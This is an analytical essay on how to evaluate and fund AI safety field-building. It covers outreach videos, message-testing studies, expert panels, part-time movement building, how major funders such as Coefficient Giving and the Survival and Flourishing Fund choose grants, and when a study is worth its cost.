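People also disagree about whether minutes are the right measure. Dickens suspects that someone's first minute on a subject matters far more than their hundredth. When he re-ranked the channels by views per dollar, Trazzi's TikTok clips came first with 217, compared with 36 for AI in Context and 7 for Miles. Abramovitch replied that hardly anyone has ever acted on a video shorter than a minute. He would rather have 5 or 6 million people watch for an hour than 100 million watch for two minutes, which implies that he values a minute of the short video at most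 1.8 times as much as a minute of the long one.

Advertising prices offer some outside evidence. Drew Spartz, who runs the channel AI Species, earned about $4 per thousand views on a 10-minute video and $7 on a 40-minute one. The extra 30 minutes therefore earned a quarter as much per minute as the first ten, which supports Dickens. But Spartz also said that short clips earn 10 to 100 times less per view than long videos, and that their makers struggle to get viewers to do anything. I think the later minutes of a long video are worth less than the early ones, but that clips people scroll past aren't a low-cost substitute for those early minutes.

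Subtracting income from costs causes a different problem. Cognitive Revolution, a podcast, cost about $750,000 over two years and earned $500,000, so its cost in the analysis was $250,000. With another $200,000 from sponsors, its score would have been five times as high for the same audience, and at break-even it would have been infinite. A podcast that pays for itself may be excellent, but it is a poor use of a donation. Abramovitch and Chen acknowledge that the podcast somewhat breaks their formula, and that their figures are averages, while donors need marginal ones.

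The averages also come mostly from channels that found an audience. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* advertised a paid three-month programme for 20 people and justified it with an estimate of about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar. If half of the 20 never find an audience and the rest do as well as established channels, the estimate falls to about 60. A commenter with an interest in evaluating such projects made the same point about channels that started and collapsed.

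### From watching to acting

A video maker can measure action directly by asking viewers to do something countable. Siliconversations, a small YouTube channel, made a video solely to get viewers to email their representatives about AI. According to Trazzi, about 80,000 views led to 2,000 emails, a rate of 2.5%. A collaboration between ControlAI and the much larger channel Rational Animations got far more views but fewer emails. Trazzi thinks this is because Siliconversations asked relentlessly, while others tend to put a link below a general video about AI risk.

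Abramovitch and Chen's unit would not capture this difference unless someone built it into the weights. But emails are easy to count and may achieve little, and a channel that focused on generating them could neglect viewers who need two years to decide on a new career. It would help to know how many of the 2,000 emails got a reply, and whether any legislator's office changed its position. Martin Percy, who directs interactive films, suggests building questions into the videos so that makers could at least record what viewers learned.

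### Testing whether messages change minds

The cleanest way to test a message is to show it to a random half of a sample, show the other half something unrelated, and ask both halves the same questions, ideally again some weeks later. Without the comparison group, a researcher can't separate the message's effect from the effect of that week's news or of respondents' wish to give the expected answer. Much of the evidence on AI risk messages lacks a comparison group.

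In the pilot study for *Effective AI Outreach*, people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. But people who are asked whether a warning worried them know which answer is expected. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reduces this problem by surveying the audience of a Harvard book talk both before and after the event, so people didn't have to judge how far they had changed their own minds. The audience had chosen to attend, though, so the talk might have had a very different effect on the average voter.

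The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that places articles about AI risk in newspapers, reports that an average of 22% of people surveyed changed their minds and that the change persisted. The founder estimates that the articles converted about 1.8 million people. At 22%, this requires over 8 million readers, and the founder concedes that the readership figures, mostly based on circulation, may be too high. People surveyed about an article have read it, but many newspaper buyers skip it. If only a fifth of the assumed readers read the articles, the total falls to 360,000.

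*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a survey experiment that compared three groups. About 1,180 AI researchers and members of the public imagined working at a technology company whose largest AI model they had come to believe was conscious. One group was told nothing about safeguards, one was told there were none, and one was told there were some. They then rated their support for the project on a five-point scale, and average support differed between the groups by more than chance could plausibly explain. This is decent evidence that people respond to information about safeguards. But the scenario was about machine consciousness, and respondents gave their opinions in the same survey that presented it, so the experiment doesn't show whether a warning about extinction would still matter to voters at election time.

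*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The paper suggests this is because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and pay more attention to things that could happen to them. All three reasons are plausible, but the ranking would also fit many other explanations.

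It is less clear whether campaigners need to convince people about extinction at all. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), by the research consultancy Engagious, describes focus groups in which people moved a dial as they listened. Participants supported six AI policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. Engagious rewrote the script for a second round, but between the rounds the full extent of an attack by AI agents on the company Hugging Face became public. Comparing the two rounds therefore can't separate the effect of the new script from the effect of the news.

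*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a US poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, likewise found that support for oversight persisted when the question changed. It paired policies with the strongest objection to them, which makes agreement harder to dismiss as politeness. But the margin of error for the full sample was 4.2 percentage points. If half of the respondents saw each version of a question, the margin for the difference between the halves would be about 8 points, so the poll could easily miss a 5-point change in support caused by framing.

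National polls are even less useful for judging a single video. Rethink Priorities' opinion-tracking survey of about 5,600 US adults in early 2025 has a margin of error of about 1.3 points from sampling alone. AI in Context's first major video cost $126,000 and, at Dickens's figure of 36 views per dollar, got about 4.5 million views. Even if every view came from a different American adult and 22% of them changed their minds, national opinion would move by only about 0.4 points. To detect a change that small, researchers would have to promote the video in some randomly chosen towns and not in others, then survey people in both.

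### Protests and campaigns

There is even less evidence on protests about AI. Trazzi organised a march in San Francisco in March 2026, where protesters demanded that AI companies' chief executives commit to a pause if everyone else does. Transformer reports the attendance, but no change in public opinion or company policy that anyone attributed to the march. It also says there are no hard numbers on whether a more diverse movement would make regulation easier to pass. An organiser could start by polling people in the host city and a similar city before and after a march, though a crowd of 200 is probably too small to produce a visible difference.

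Trippenbach and colleagues draw on evidence from older movements, citing research on civil rights, climate and gun campaigns that put issues on the political agenda, and a historical study that credits nearly 300 American interest groups with a measurable policy outcome since 1945. This evidence shows that campaigns can work, but not how often, because a list of successful groups leaves out those that failed. A funder deciding whether to start a campaign needs to know how many groups succeeded and how many failed.

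They also expect some precedents to apply poorly to AI. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, affected opinion and policy, but its audience knew about Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War. No one has comparable memories of an AI takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through years of expert warnings, while searches for "AI regulation" rose only in August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots. I find the search data more persuasive than the message test because people searched unprompted. However, searches measure curiosity, and a person who searches for regulation may never vote on it.

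Most people already favour strong rules on AI but rank the subject low among their concerns, which matters for measurement because elites and institutions mostly decide the outcome when an issue ranks low. A campaign that raises agreement from 70% to 75% might therefore change nothing, while one that makes a few percent of voters choose a candidate based on AI policy could matter a lot. Researchers testing messages should ask people to rank AI against housing or health care, and later ask whether they contacted anyone about AI.

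### An exchange rate between minutes and research years

A donor choosing between a video channel and a fellowship has to convert viewer-minutes into quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) or a similar unit, even if only by instinct. In an example with invented numbers, a channel and a fellowship each receive $100,000. The channel produces 200 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar, or 20 million in total, and the fellowship produces 4 research years.

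| Minutes worth one research year | Value of the channel | Value of the fellowship | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 20 research years | 4 research years | Channel |
| 5 million | 4 research years | 4 research years | Equal |
| 20 million | 1 research year | 4 research years | Fellowship |

Nobody has measured the rate in the first column, and Abramovitch's conversations show how widely estimates of it can vary. The original estimate for Miles comes to 379 million quality-adjusted minutes, and three people credited him with their careers, which is about 126 million minutes per career. If a career is worth 4.5 research years after discounting, as in the Center for AI Safety's model, one research year takes 28 million minutes, and the fellowship is clearly the better option. But Abramovitch heard about those three careers by talking to only about 50 people, so he may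 have missed others. If Miles has led 30 people into the field, one research year takes 2.8 million minutes, and the channel is the better option.

This conversion also ignores political effects. The emails from Siliconversations' viewers would count as zero research years, as a policy fellowship does, so a donor who cares about legislation needs another conversion, for example from emails to votes in Congress.

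Fellowships could narrow the range for careers with little effort by asking applicants which videos they had watched before deciding to apply, and whether they would have applied anyway. Some answers would be wrong, because people forget that a friend sent them the video that moved them. But a few thousand application forms a year would still help to distinguish three careers from thirty.

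## Who should do the comparing when most experts are busy

Fellowship applicants would need only a minute to say which videos they watched, but someone has to write the question, persuade several fellowships to use it and publish the answers. Someone also has to run hiring forms, surveys and follow-ups of rejected applicants. The people best able to interpret the results are mostly busy with more urgent work, so Slattery wanted to pay experts for a few hours a year and persuade them to give many more hours.

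### Panels of paid experts

Slattery proposed standing panels for the different parts of the AI safety community. Members would agree in advance to take part in paid surveys, interviews and focus groups, and organisers would repeat the surveys regularly. When members disagreed, organisers would look for the cause by holding debates between research organisations or by turning the disagreement into predictions and testing them.

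He gave examples of how people could use the results. If technical organisations expected to hire 100 engineers with a particular skill over the next year, training programmes could plan for that number. If 30% of a panel thought a certain kind of project might do net harm and explained why, organisers of such projects could add supervision or start with a pilot, then check in a later survey whether fewer people were worried.

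A panel like this would take little research time. Fifty members each answering four one-hour surveys a year would spend 200 hours in total, about a tenth of one researcher's full-time year. At $150 an hour, the rate in the experiment that compared AI agents with human researchers, their time would cost $30,000.

An hour may be too short to compare unfamiliar projects, however. In *Lightcone Commons* (2026), Oliver Habryka announced a platform that helps donors divide their money between projects. He advises donors who want to pick the projects themselves to set aside about 50 hours for reading applications and questioning applicants. If ten experts did the same, they would use a quarter of a research year, or $75,000 at $150 an hour. The field spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year, so this cost isn't a good reason to do without a panel. It is harder to recruit experts who would rather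 finish a paper than earn that rate.

### A tenth of an expert's time

Slattery's larger request was for fractional movement building, in which people split their time between movement building and direct work. He suggested that experts in technical work or governance spend about 10% of their time on activities such as conferences, talks and mentoring. For technical novices, with one or two years' experience in machine learning, he suggested 25–75%. Novices could help senior researchers teach, present and organise, especially if they doubted they would solve hard research problems before advanced AI arrived. People could also do their movement building in blocks, such as three months a year.

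Slattery favours part-time movement building partly because much of what a newcomer needs to know exists only in experts' heads. A lecturer who spends 20% of the week on AI safety can reach hundreds of students through ordinary courses, but would lose that access by resigning to become a full-time movement builder. Slattery expected his own contacts to find such a move strange or even cultish. He also argues that far more people can spare a tenth of their time than can change jobs, and that their employers often pay for the hours.

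If all technical staff gave up a tenth of their time, the loss would be substantial. McAleese counted about 600 of them in 2025, so it would equal about 60 full-time people. Each expert would lose 0.1 research years per year. Suppose that a new researcher of equal ability contributes 4.5 research years over a career, after the Center for AI Safety's discount of 20% a year. By a rough calculation, the expert then breaks even by raising the chance of gaining one such recruit by 0.1 / 4.5 ≈ 2 percentage points a year. If the recruit is only a tenth as productive as the expert, the required increase is 22 points.

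Slattery's case is therefore strong for experts who often meet and can influence people as able as themselves, but weak for experts who would spend the time giving an introductory talk that any good organiser could give.

His range for novices is harder to defend. Their research time produces less, but they also need it to learn. Someone who spends 75% of two years on movement building gets only half a year of research practice, and employers say they lack senior people who can supervise others. A novice who has already decided against a research career doesn't have this problem.

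Linsefors thought fractional movement building was a good idea but didn't want to prescribe it for everyone. She told Slattery that about half of the AI safety community builders she knew already worked this way, which was more than he expected. Researchers also run most academic workshops, and hobbyists run their own events. She argued that doing both keeps organisers in touch with what practitioners need, because many organisers start when they notice a gap in their own work.

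Fellowships depend on this kind of part-time help. Pivotal, a nine-week research fellowship in London, gives each of its roughly 25 fellows a weekly meeting with an outside mentor. If each meeting lasts an hour, the mentors give about 225 hours per round. Grantmakers also mentor fellows. MATS's *Coefficient Giving* lists staff at the funder of that name who mentor fellows in founding organisations and field-building.

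However, none of this involves comparing projects. A mentor who meets one fellow every week learns a lot about that fellow but almost nothing about whether the money would have been better spent on a video channel. Experts who accept Slattery's 10% could spend a few of those 200 hours a year on a panel.

### Which experts, and who might be making things worse

In March 2023, Yonatan Cale asked Slattery how he would choose his experts. Slattery said he would survey credible ones. Cale replied that this didn't answer the question, and that even choosing them "by forum karma" (the votes their posts receive) would be more concrete, though he wasn't recommending it. Slattery then suggested people who had published a paper on AI safety, received funding for such work or worked at a relevant organisation.

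Cale worried that some of these people may be making the situation worse. They might sincerely tell a movement builder that they mainly need more staff. He had no data, but said he wouldn't be surprised if 85% of safety researchers favoured some research that directly makes AI more capable. He therefore wouldn't find it helpful to know that 85% of researchers recommended a particular research agenda.

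Slattery answered that ignoring experts would leave people with only their own intuitions. He suggested letting readers see the ratings of, say, the ten researchers they trusted most. He also thought that if 85% of researchers really did favour advancing capabilities, learning this would change his mind about many things and start a debate that otherwise wouldn't happen.

Cale is right that the choice of experts can decide the result. The field's existing reviewers, funders and employers decide who gets papers, grants and jobs, so a panel chosen by these criteria would share their mistakes. It would include researchers who helped to develop RLHF at OpenAI, which Ngo thinks did harm, and would leave out an economist who has thought hard about AI but never applied for a grant. Slattery's filter works well for readers who know whom they trust, but newcomers usually don't. Cale spent several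 months forming his own view of whom to trust and which research made sense, and recommended starting there. If 1,000 newcomers each spent three months on this, it would take 250 years of work in total. Publishing disagreements between named experts, with their reasons, could shorten that considerably.

Cale also warned against making the number of contributors a target without a good theory of change. An organiser whose funding depends on recruitment has a reason to lower standards and little reason to ask what the recruits do next. Slattery conceded that better vocabulary wouldn't separate good movement building from bad. He suggested that people who do direct work could check what recruiters and writers tell the public. This would catch factual errors, but it wouldn't prevent the harm Cale had in mind if the checkers were the wrong experts. It would be safer to keep counting contributors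 for planning but judge organisers on what their recruits do two years later, including how many end up making AI more capable.

### Whether a ranking would produce groupthink

Linsefors had a different objection, which was that she feared groupthink. She wanted community builders to ask which projects are good rather than which ones people generally consider good. She also worried that people who need to secure a career would choose whatever looks most obviously good to a funder, and thought community building could end up doing net harm this way.

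Slattery disagreed. He said his opinions on careers and charities would be worse without the research of 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, because nobody has time to investigate everything. He wanted newcomers to read an expert evaluation first and then decide whether they agreed. He also argued that groupthink is easier to notice and challenge in a published rating than in opinions scattered over many forum comments.

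Slattery and Linsefors could both get most of what they want if experts rated projects privately before seeing anyone else's ratings, so they don't copy one another's mistakes. The organisers could then publish every rating with its reasons, and repeat the survey after a discussion to see who changed their mind. Newcomers would get the help Slattery wants for them, while someone like Linsefors could ignore the average and read the dissenters' reasons.

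An average can hide individual objections like those in the replies Slattery collected. One anonymous critic argued against AI safety field-building altogether, because they thought that spreading the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's ideas had drawn people towards building AGI, and that the institute had neglected what economists know about how AI will develop. Another was tired of seeing reasonable ideas, such as an open letter about slowing down research, stall after a contrarian objection.

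Linsefors also advised Slattery to do some ordinary movement building before trying to coordinate other people's work, and he agreed. Another commenter saw nothing wrong with starting at the general level. Linsefors's advice seems better for anyone who wants to run a panel, because someone who has organised a course knows which questions organisers need answered.

### How funders choose in practice

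In practice, funders do much of the comparing. The table shows six of the funders listed in *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), which gives best guesses for spending on all AI safety work, including direct work.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff | How it chooses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | 70 | Mostly through its own staff's research |
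| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | 13 | Mainly by advising wealthy donors |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | 2 | Through a team led by an OpenAI co-founder |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | 8 | Through recommenders who advise its donor |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20 million | 2 | Through evaluators whom donors can follow |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million | 1 | Through regrantors, who each decide alone how to spend a budget |

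Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the roughly $1.8 billion in the bulletin's forecast for all the funders it lists. In 2025, Manifund made 234 grants averaging about $26,000, while Coefficient made 226 averaging about $1.8 million. Regrantors therefore try out many small projects, and a few large funders decide which ones grow.

Coefficient Giving has less staff time for each dollar it grants than it used to. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025. Staff time is still its main limit, even though it has shortened its investigations and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. It approved $10 million for a new mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation.

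Coefficient's grantmakers also increasingly identify something the field lacks, recruit a founder and help to start the project, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruitment post by a member of Coefficient's staff. This takes much more staff time per dollar than answering applications, and Coefficient closed one open call for proposals to make room for it. A small team's view of what is missing therefore strongly influences which programmes exist.

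A commenter who has sometimes recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund asked why Coefficient needs so many more grantmakers if the fund's approach works. The fund hires people for a month or two, and they move millions of dollars to organisations that seem good and underfunded. The post's author replied that a good organisation may lack money because it wants other donors, because its next project falls below Coefficient's standard, or because Coefficient funded it recently or hasn't had time to look at it again. So an organiser can't treat the lack of a grant as a negative verdict. Another commenter suggested that Coefficient tell the fund which reason applies to each organisation. This would take Coefficient very little time and would stop other donors from mistaking a delay for a rejection.

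Someone else pointed out that Coefficient's early grant to OpenAI looks terrible in hindsight, and asked for a public review of what went wrong. This is the same worry Cale had, but about an expert with a billion dollars.

### Funders that keep the disagreement

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's process resembles Slattery's panel more closely. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* reports that twelve recommenders advised its donor, Jaan Tallinn, on a total of $34 million in grants. Each recommender estimated how valuable further money would be to each applicant as that applicant's total grew, then adjusted the estimates after talking to the others. Tallinn made similar estimates for the recommenders to decide how far to follow each one. Software then calculated the grants from all these estimates.

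The result shows disagreement that an average would have hidden. AI Safety Camp got nothing from the six recommenders in the main group and $200,000 from three people chosen for a special interest in freedom. MATS got $289,000 from the main group and nothing from the other three. Alignment Ecosystem Development, whose project list Linsefors had recommended to Slattery, got $91,000, nearly all of it from the main group. A group that gave nothing may have disliked the project, or it may have seen less value in adding to the other group's money. The fund publishes the amounts without the reasons, so outsiders can't tell which.

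Lightcone Commons, which expects to announce its first grants around 23 October 2026, uses a similar method and shares more of the reasoning with donors. Evaluators list projects in the order they would fund them, and donors list projects, evaluators or both. When several donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Donors can also watch the evaluators debate, and Habryka suggests about 10 hours of this for a donor who doesn't yet trust any evaluator. Evaluators earn 2% of the money that follows their recommendations, or $400,000 in total for a $20 million round. This pays for careful reading, but evaluators earn nothing for warning that a project would do harm.

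No one on the platform can block a grant that someone else wants to make. This protects unusual projects from a cautious majority, but it also means that a harmful project can get funded if just one person likes it. If ten evaluators judge such a project independently and each has a 5% chance of mistaking it for a good one, the chance that at least one makes that mistake is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%. This hardly matters for a small reading group, but if the project is a national campaign that could discredit other groups, donors should read the reasons of the evaluators who said no.

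AI systems can also do part of the work. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* (2026), by an employee of the forecasting company FutureSearch, describes an AI forecaster that estimated, for each of 18 proposals, how likely outsiders were to make serious use of the work by the end of 2028 if the donor gave nothing, part of the request or all of it. For AI Safety Camp, the estimated chance that recognised safety organisations or researchers would adopt results from at least two of its projects rose from 16% with no money to 26% with $50,000. For ControlAI, the estimated chance of getting 250 parliamentarians to sign its statements rose from 39% with no money to 70% with $1 million.

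Comparing each proposal's forecast with and without the donation is the right approach, and the forecaster read an average of 39 pages per proposal without taking any expert's time. But the rises of 10 points for the camp and 31 for ControlAI don't show which is the better choice, because the two outcomes aren't equally valuable. The camp's forecast also leaves out the careers the camp may change, which are probably its main benefit. The company excluded Mox, which provides shared space for the community, because its work didn't fit this kind of outcome. No one will know until 2029 how accurate the forecasts were, and the author's employer sells the tool.

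### What funders want from field-builders

Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* sets out what its field-building programme will pay for. Projects should help new people into the field, support those already in it, or contribute to public discussion of advanced AI. It suspects that programmes on information security and on governing computing power are relatively neglected. It particularly likes events that do one of the following:

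- connect experienced professionals with newcomers;
- reach a new audience;
- give people in one kind of work their first place to meet;
- bring together groups that disagree or have complementary views.

Coefficient aims to decide on most applications within three months. Its criteria help applicants check whether they are eligible, but not how a retreat for law students would compare with a podcast. Stanford PACS, a centre for the study of philanthropy, has published a more general account of how Coefficient assesses uncertain projects. According to this account, Coefficient looks for a credible theory of change, people with the right expertise, and the possibility of gradual progress even if the goal is distant.

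The Survival and Flourishing Fund has no comparable list for field-building. Its recommenders apply their own standards, and the only question they must all consider is how much good the next dollar would do. An applicant to Coefficient should therefore show how a project fills a gap that Coefficient recognises. An applicant to the fund may only need to convince one or two recommenders thoroughly.

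Founders also make choices, by running pilots. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* invites people to start AI safety organisations, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* describes grants of $200,000 to $2 million to test an idea over 9 to 18 months. If the test is going well after three months, founders can apply for more. Coefficient recommends that they first talk to anyone doing similar work, since it may be better to start a team at an existing organisation. Founders can also go through an incubator. One of the organisations Catalyze Impact has presented is AI Leadership Collective, which runs fellowships for AI company employees who want to start safety projects at work. A pilot tests whether people come and what they do next, which no panel can know in advance. But founders who have left a job for a project are poor judges of whether to close it.

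### When a study is worth its cost

Panels, evaluators and pilots all use money or time that could go to the projects themselves. An invented example shows when they are worth using. A donor can spend a fixed budget on either of two options. Option A yields 20 units of benefit. Option B is equally likely to yield 40 or 5, an average of 22.5. Without further information, a donor who wants the most benefit on average should choose B.

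A perfect study would tell the donor which B they were facing. Half of the time they would choose B and get 40, and the other half they would choose A and get 20, so the average would be

0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 20 = 30.

If the study takes 10% of the budget and benefits shrink in proportion, 27 units are left. This is still clearly better than 22.5.

Real studies are sometimes wrong, so suppose this one is right 75% of the time. After a favourable result, B yields 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 5 = 31.25 on average. After an unfavourable one, B yields 13.75, so the donor switches to A and gets 20. The two results are equally likely, so the average is 25.6 before the cost of the study and about 23.1 after it. The donor gains about half a unit from doing the study.

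| How often the study is right | Average before its cost | Average after its cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always | 30 | 27 |
| 75% | 25.6 | 23.1 |
| 71% | 25 | 22.5 |
| 57% or less | 22.5 | 20.25 |

At 71%, the study only just pays for itself. At 57% or below, even a free study has no value, because the donor should choose B whatever it finds. Before paying for any survey or evaluation, a donor should therefore ask which result would change their choice, and not pay if none would.

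The size of the decision a study informs matters as much as the study's accuracy. A $30,000 study costs 10% of a $300,000 grant, which is about the average grant in Coefficient's field-building programme according to UC Santa Cruz's *Open call*. If the same study guides $3 million of spending, it costs 1%, and the average after cost rises from 23.1 to 25.4. This is the best argument for funders to share results. For the same reason, a donor considering AI Safety Camp's request for $50,000 shouldn't pay for another $10,000 assessment alone. In this example, a study that is right 75% of the time is worth at most 12% of the budget, and the assessment would take 20%.

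Delay can outweigh the benefit of a study. If benefits lose 20% of their value each year, waiting six months for the imperfect study reduces the expected 23.1 units to 20.6, and choosing B at once would have been better. A pilot recovers part of its cost. If the donor spends the 10% on a small version of B, that money produces 2.25 units on average while the donor learns. If the pilot is as accurate as the 75% study, the total is 25.3 units.

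### A procedure for one person

Someone without a panel or a grant can still compare their options carefully. For example, an operations manager at a transport company might have one free day a week and want to run a short evening course that prepares experienced managers for jobs in AI safety.

1. State the theory of change in a few sentences. Experienced managers take the course and learn enough about AI safety to impress employers. They get jobs that would otherwise have stayed empty, and researchers spend less time on administration.
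2. Name the assumption that matters most. This is usually the one that would ruin the plan if it were false and that the planner is least sure of. Here it is that employers will hire someone after a few evenings of preparation. Finding a room also matters, but it isn't in doubt.
3. Ask two people who disagree. One could be an employer who has successfully hired an outsider, and the other an employer who insists on knowledge of the field. The manager should ask each of them, separately, what they expect to happen and what would change their mind. They may also know of someone who already runs such a course and needs help. Linsefors found that people often don't know what already exists.
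4. Run a small trial that is easy to reverse. The manager could teach six people over four evenings and keep their job. A course can simply stop, whereas a misleading video may keep circulating. Slattery considered marketing, advocacy and entrepreneurship especially risky, and warned that some harms don't show up in a trial.
5. Set in advance what would end it. For example, the manager could decide to stop if none of the six has reached a final interview within six months, or if an employer reports that the course taught people something seriously wrong. They should write this down and give it to one of their two advisers, because it is easy to find excuses later.

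A manager can learn something useful from only six participants. Suppose a good course would get a third of its participants to a final interview, and only 5% would get there if the course made no difference. The chance that none of the six gets there is (2/3)⁶ ≈ 9% for the good course and 0.95⁶ ≈ 74% for the useless one, so closing the course if none does would usually be the right decision. If the manager instead required at least two final interviews, they would close a good course 35% of the time.

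The trial can't show whether the participants took interviews from equally good candidates. The manager could ask each employer whom they would have interviewed instead and how long the job had been open.
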